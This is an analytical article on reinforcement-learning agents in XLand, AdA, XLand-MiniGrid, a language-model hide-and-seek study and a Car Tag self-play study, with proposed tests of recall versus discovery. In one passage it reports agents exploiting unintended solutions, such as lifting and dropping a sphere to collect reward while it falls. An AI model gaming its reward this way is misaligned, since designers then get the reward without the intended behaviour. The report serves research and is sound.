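In one task, the agent had to place a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple cube while keeping the black and yellow cubes apart. The solution is a row with purple in the middle. For most of a minute, the agent kept pushing the cubes together, looking at them, and moving them again, until it happened on a correct arrangement and stopped.

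An agent that moved cubes at random would eventually produce the right arrangement and then spoil it, so the agent's stopping is more informative than its shuffling. The agent had no access to its reward, so it had to recognise success from what it saw. Stooke and colleagues found support for this in the agent's network. They grouped the internal activity recorded in 30,000 games and could tell from the groups whether the agent was in a rewarding state with a balanced accuracy of at least 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

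Another task put a purple pyramid on a higher floor with no ramp leading to it, which could not happen in the training worlds. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed with one end on the upper floor. It froze the slab with its gadget and walked up. The agent clearly used the slab with skill, but may have got it into position by luck. DeepMind says such behaviours "often appear to be accidental", though they occur consistently. The agent failed when a task required several ramps in a row, which suggests it could use a ramp more reliably than it could plan to build one.

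In a third task, the agent could earn reward in any of three ways. It first took a black pyramid towards an orange floor. After about two and a half seconds, a yellow sphere came into view, and the agent took the pyramid to it instead, which also satisfied its goal. The network's estimates of future reward changed at the same moment. This flexibility was partly designed into the network, which estimates separately how much reward each option would bring. If one option looks better than the goal as a whole, the network acts as though that option were its only goal.

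The agent also coped when its goal changed partway through a game, although this never happened in training. In 500 simple tasks with a motionless co-player, it did almost as well after the change as when the researchers cleared its memory and let it start afresh.

Agents sometimes found solutions the designers had not intended. In a task where a sphere must not touch the bottom of a slope or be held, the fourth-generation agent repeatedly lifted the sphere and dropped it, earning reward while it fell. The fifth-generation agent trapped the sphere against a wall with its body. In XLand's rock-paper-scissors, against an opponent that only ever goes for the yellow sphere, the fifth-generation agent took the yellow sphere and kept it. This worked against that opponent, but the agent did not look for the purple sphere, which beats yellow, so the result does not show that it understood the rock-paper-scissors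 cycle.

### Cooperation between copies

Two further games tested whether agents get in each other's way. In the first, one player could put either a purple or a yellow sphere on an orange floor, while the other needed to put the yellow sphere on a grey floor. Both spheres were equally far away, so the first player's only reason to prefer the purple sphere was to avoid a conflict. Later copies of the agent chose the purple sphere more often, even though this did not necessarily increase their reward.

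The second game was a version of Chicken, in which each player can cooperate or try to dominate, and neither earns anything if both try to dominate. As training went on, agents cooperated more with copies of themselves, but they tended to dominate copies from much earlier in training. Stooke and colleagues suggest that cooperation needs two capable players. Alternatively, a weak opponent may fail to compete for the better outcome, which would make a strong agent appear to dominate even if it treated every opponent the same way. Replacing the early copy with a capable player restricted to slow movement would help distinguish these explanations.

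### What 100 million more steps added

The researchers then trained the final agent further on some of the hand-written tasks, for 100 million steps each, or about 110,000 games in about 30 minutes. Its average score rose from 39% to 77% of the 900-point limit. A new network trained for the same 30 minutes averaged 9% and scored zero on most of the tasks.

Stooke and colleagues also report an average improvement of 340%, although 77% is only about twice 39%. Both figures can be right if the percentage gains were very large on tasks where the agent had started close to zero. In one of these tasks, the agent had to lead a co-player to a particular floor, which it had never managed before the extra training but did consistently afterward.

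These gains are much larger than those of OpenAI's agents on their transfer tests, which fits Baker and colleagues' expectation that more varied training would help. But the two projects also used different networks, tasks and amounts of training, so this is not a controlled test of that expectation. The comparison with a new network shows how useful the trained agent is to someone who already has it, but leaves out the 200 billion steps of training that produced it.

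### Later XLand agents

DeepMind's next agent, AdA, described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, learns a task's hidden rules while playing. Its network stays fixed during play, but it keeps its memory from one attempt to the next, so it can try a combination of objects, remember the result and do better next time. A wrong combination may make the objects disappear and leave the task impossible until the next attempt.

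The researchers compared AdA with human players on 30 hand-written tasks. Both improved with repeated attempts, and AdA improved at least as fast on most tasks. People complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores. People could solve a few tasks that AdA could not, including one that required using an object as a tool to move another.

More varied training also helped. Agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks did better on unfamiliar ones than agents trained on 200 million, and the difference was greater for larger networks. The researchers also improved the task filter by favouring tasks where the agent seemed furthest below the reward it could earn.

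An agent with this kind of memory might learn a particular seeker's habits over several games, which the 2021 agent could not do if its memory was cleared after each game. But AdA's experiments do not show whether it would, because the version that trained with other players played only fully cooperative games, in which both players share a goal. Two copies of AdA did much better together than one copy did with a partner acting at random. The researchers take this as evidence that the copies divide the work, although a random partner can also ruin a task by combining the wrong objects.

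Few outside researchers could build on this work directly. In *XLand-MiniGrid*, Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) point out that XLand is not public and that a single training run of AdA took five weeks. They built an open-source alternative on a flat grid, which runs at millions of steps per second on graphics processors. Each task has a tree of rules that the agent cannot see. The agent might have to put a blue pyramid beside a purple square to make a red circle, then take the red circle to a green circle. Other rules use up the same objects and leave the agent stuck, so it cannot succeed by trying everything.

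Nikulin and colleagues greatly reduced the compute needed to study how agents adapt to new rules, but their tasks are single-agent puzzles with no opponent that also adapts. Together, the two later projects provide much evidence about learning hidden rules quickly but little about hide-and-seek.

### A pretrained model plays hide-and-seek

The agents in *AgentGarten* are instances of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A simulator tracks where everything is, and a video model turns the visible shapes into realistic first-person images. The agents see only these images. They write short Python programs to move around and handle objects, then look at the result.

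One hider arranges the scene and hands control to one seeker. Each role starts with an empty *playbook*, a folder of short notes that may include code. After every round of five games, each role reviews its own programs and images, works out what went wrong and adds notes for the players in the next round. As with AdA, the network does not change, but here the memory is text that researchers can read.

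| | OpenAI's study | AgentGarten |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | untrained network | pretrained model |
| Players | one to three per team, acting at once | one hider, then one seeker |
| Observations | positions as numbers | generated images |
| Actions | a push, turn, grab or lock at each step | short programs |
| What changes with experience | the network | written notes |
| Shelters | about 25 million games | by round 4, at most 20 games |
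| Ramp use | about 100 million games | by round 10, at most 50 games |

The ratio of 25 million to 20 is more than a million, but the researchers warn against reading it as a ratio of learning efficiency. OpenAI's agents started from nothing, while the pretrained model mainly had to apply what it already knew through a camera and a set of movement commands. The researchers are less careful in the paper's abstract, where they contrast four rounds with millions and call this a substantial gain in learning efficiency.

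The milestones also differ. The paper's comparison lists the second milestone as using ramps to enter shelters, but in the games it describes, a seeker carries a ramp to an inner wall and climbs over. That wall is part of the layout and is the same obstacle whatever the hider does, whereas OpenAI's seekers were responding to forts that hiders had built. The paper also reports no hider securing the ramps in response. The hider finishes before the seeker starts, so the game has no chase, which was the first stage of OpenAI's progression.

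All of this comes from one recorded run. Without repeated runs or scores for each round, nobody can tell whether round 4 is typical, or whether the players won more often as their notes accumulated. The researchers give scores for four other worlds, with one episode per round. Two cars sharing a narrow bridge cut their crossing time steadily from 71 seconds to 41. A loader moving rocks in a quarry scored 30, 0, 30 and 90.9 out of 100. The bridge results look like learning, but the quarry results could also be one lucky attempt after three poor ones. Several fresh attempts without notes would show how much scores vary by chance.

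### Writing programs to play tag

*Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025) includes the kind of comparison that the hide-and-seek run lacks, but for a simpler pursuit game. The language model GPT-4o wrote complete programs for *Car Tag*, a classic problem set on an endless empty plane. A fast pursuer with a wide turning circle has 1,000 steps to catch a slower evader that can turn freely, and the evader earns more the longer it lasts.

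The model wrote 250 programs for each side under each of four methods. In the simplest, it saw the current pursuer, the current evader and the result of their contest, then tried to improve one of them. Two other methods kept an archive of earlier programs and prompted the model for something new. One of these ignored how well the programs played, while the other replaced an archived program when a similar one scored higher. In the fourth, a control, the model saw an earlier program and wrote another without seeing any results.

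The best pursuers searched through possible future moves or evolved a plan by repeated variation and selection. Good evaders were simpler, and often predicted where the pursuer was heading and moved away. In a tournament of the best programs, the method that combined novelty with performance produced strong pursuers and evaders, which matched or beat the programs written by people. The differences between methods were not statistically significant.

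The control also produced pursuers that beat two human-written ones, although its evaders were weaker. Dharna and colleagues suggest that the model could already produce good solutions because textbooks and public code cover this kind of control problem thoroughly. If so, competition did more to select and adjust known methods than to produce new ones. Some evaders steered around imaginary obstacles on the empty plane. This may have made them harder to predict, but it also looks like a routine carried over from a different problem.

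Keeping an archive increased variety, but the researchers measured variety by comparing the text of the programs, and programs with very different code can produce similar movements. For hide-and-seek, a measure based on recorded movements would be closer to what "strategy" usually means.

### Recalling a strategy or finding it again

Accounts of OpenAI's study, with pictures of the forts and ramps, have been online since 2019, so a model released in 2026 has very probably trained on some of them. If that model builds a shelter when playing as a hider, there are at least three possible explanations. It may be repeating what it has read about this game. It may be using general knowledge, as a person who had never heard of the study would if asked to hide in a room full of panels. Or it may have learned from its earlier games that shelters work. More than one of these can be true, for instance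 if the model knows from the start that ramps are useful but needs ten rounds to learn how to carry one.

This problem does not arise in the same form for XLand's agents, because their training games came from a generator and DeepMind could check whether a test game was among them. Nobody can check a person's or a model's general knowledge in that way, and *AgentGarten* reports no test for recall.

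The easiest test would be to give the model the rules before its first game and ask it to predict the strategies. If its answer includes forts and ramps, it did not discover those ideas by playing, though it might still have had to learn how to carry them out. Researchers could then run many games, emptying the playbooks before each one. If shelters and ramp crossings appeared as often as they do in round 10, the notes would have contributed little.

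Neither test separates what a model learned about the 2019 study from ordinary knowledge about ramps. A test of box surfing could, because everyday experience doesn't suggest that it would work. If seekers tried it early in a simulator without the flaw that made it possible, they would probably be drawing on the study. If they never tried it, that would be weaker evidence against this, because a model might have retained details about the forts but not about box surfing.

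To test for discovery, researchers need a game whose best strategies have not been published. They could borrow AdA's hidden rules, so that putting two particular objects together opens a wall or makes a panel transparent. Each run would use new rules, and a system such as Fig could help generate the variants. Players that learned to use these rules, and then to defend against an opponent who used them, would have found strategies they could not have read about. If they kept building shelters from panels that had turned transparent, they would be relying on old knowledge that no longer worked.

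The most direct test would compare two models that differ only in whether their training text included accounts of the hide-and-seek study. Training a large model twice would be very expensive, but two smaller models might be enough if both could handle the images and write working programs. Any difference in how soon the models built shelters would measure what the accounts contributed, and any strategies they shared would have to come from general knowledge or from play.
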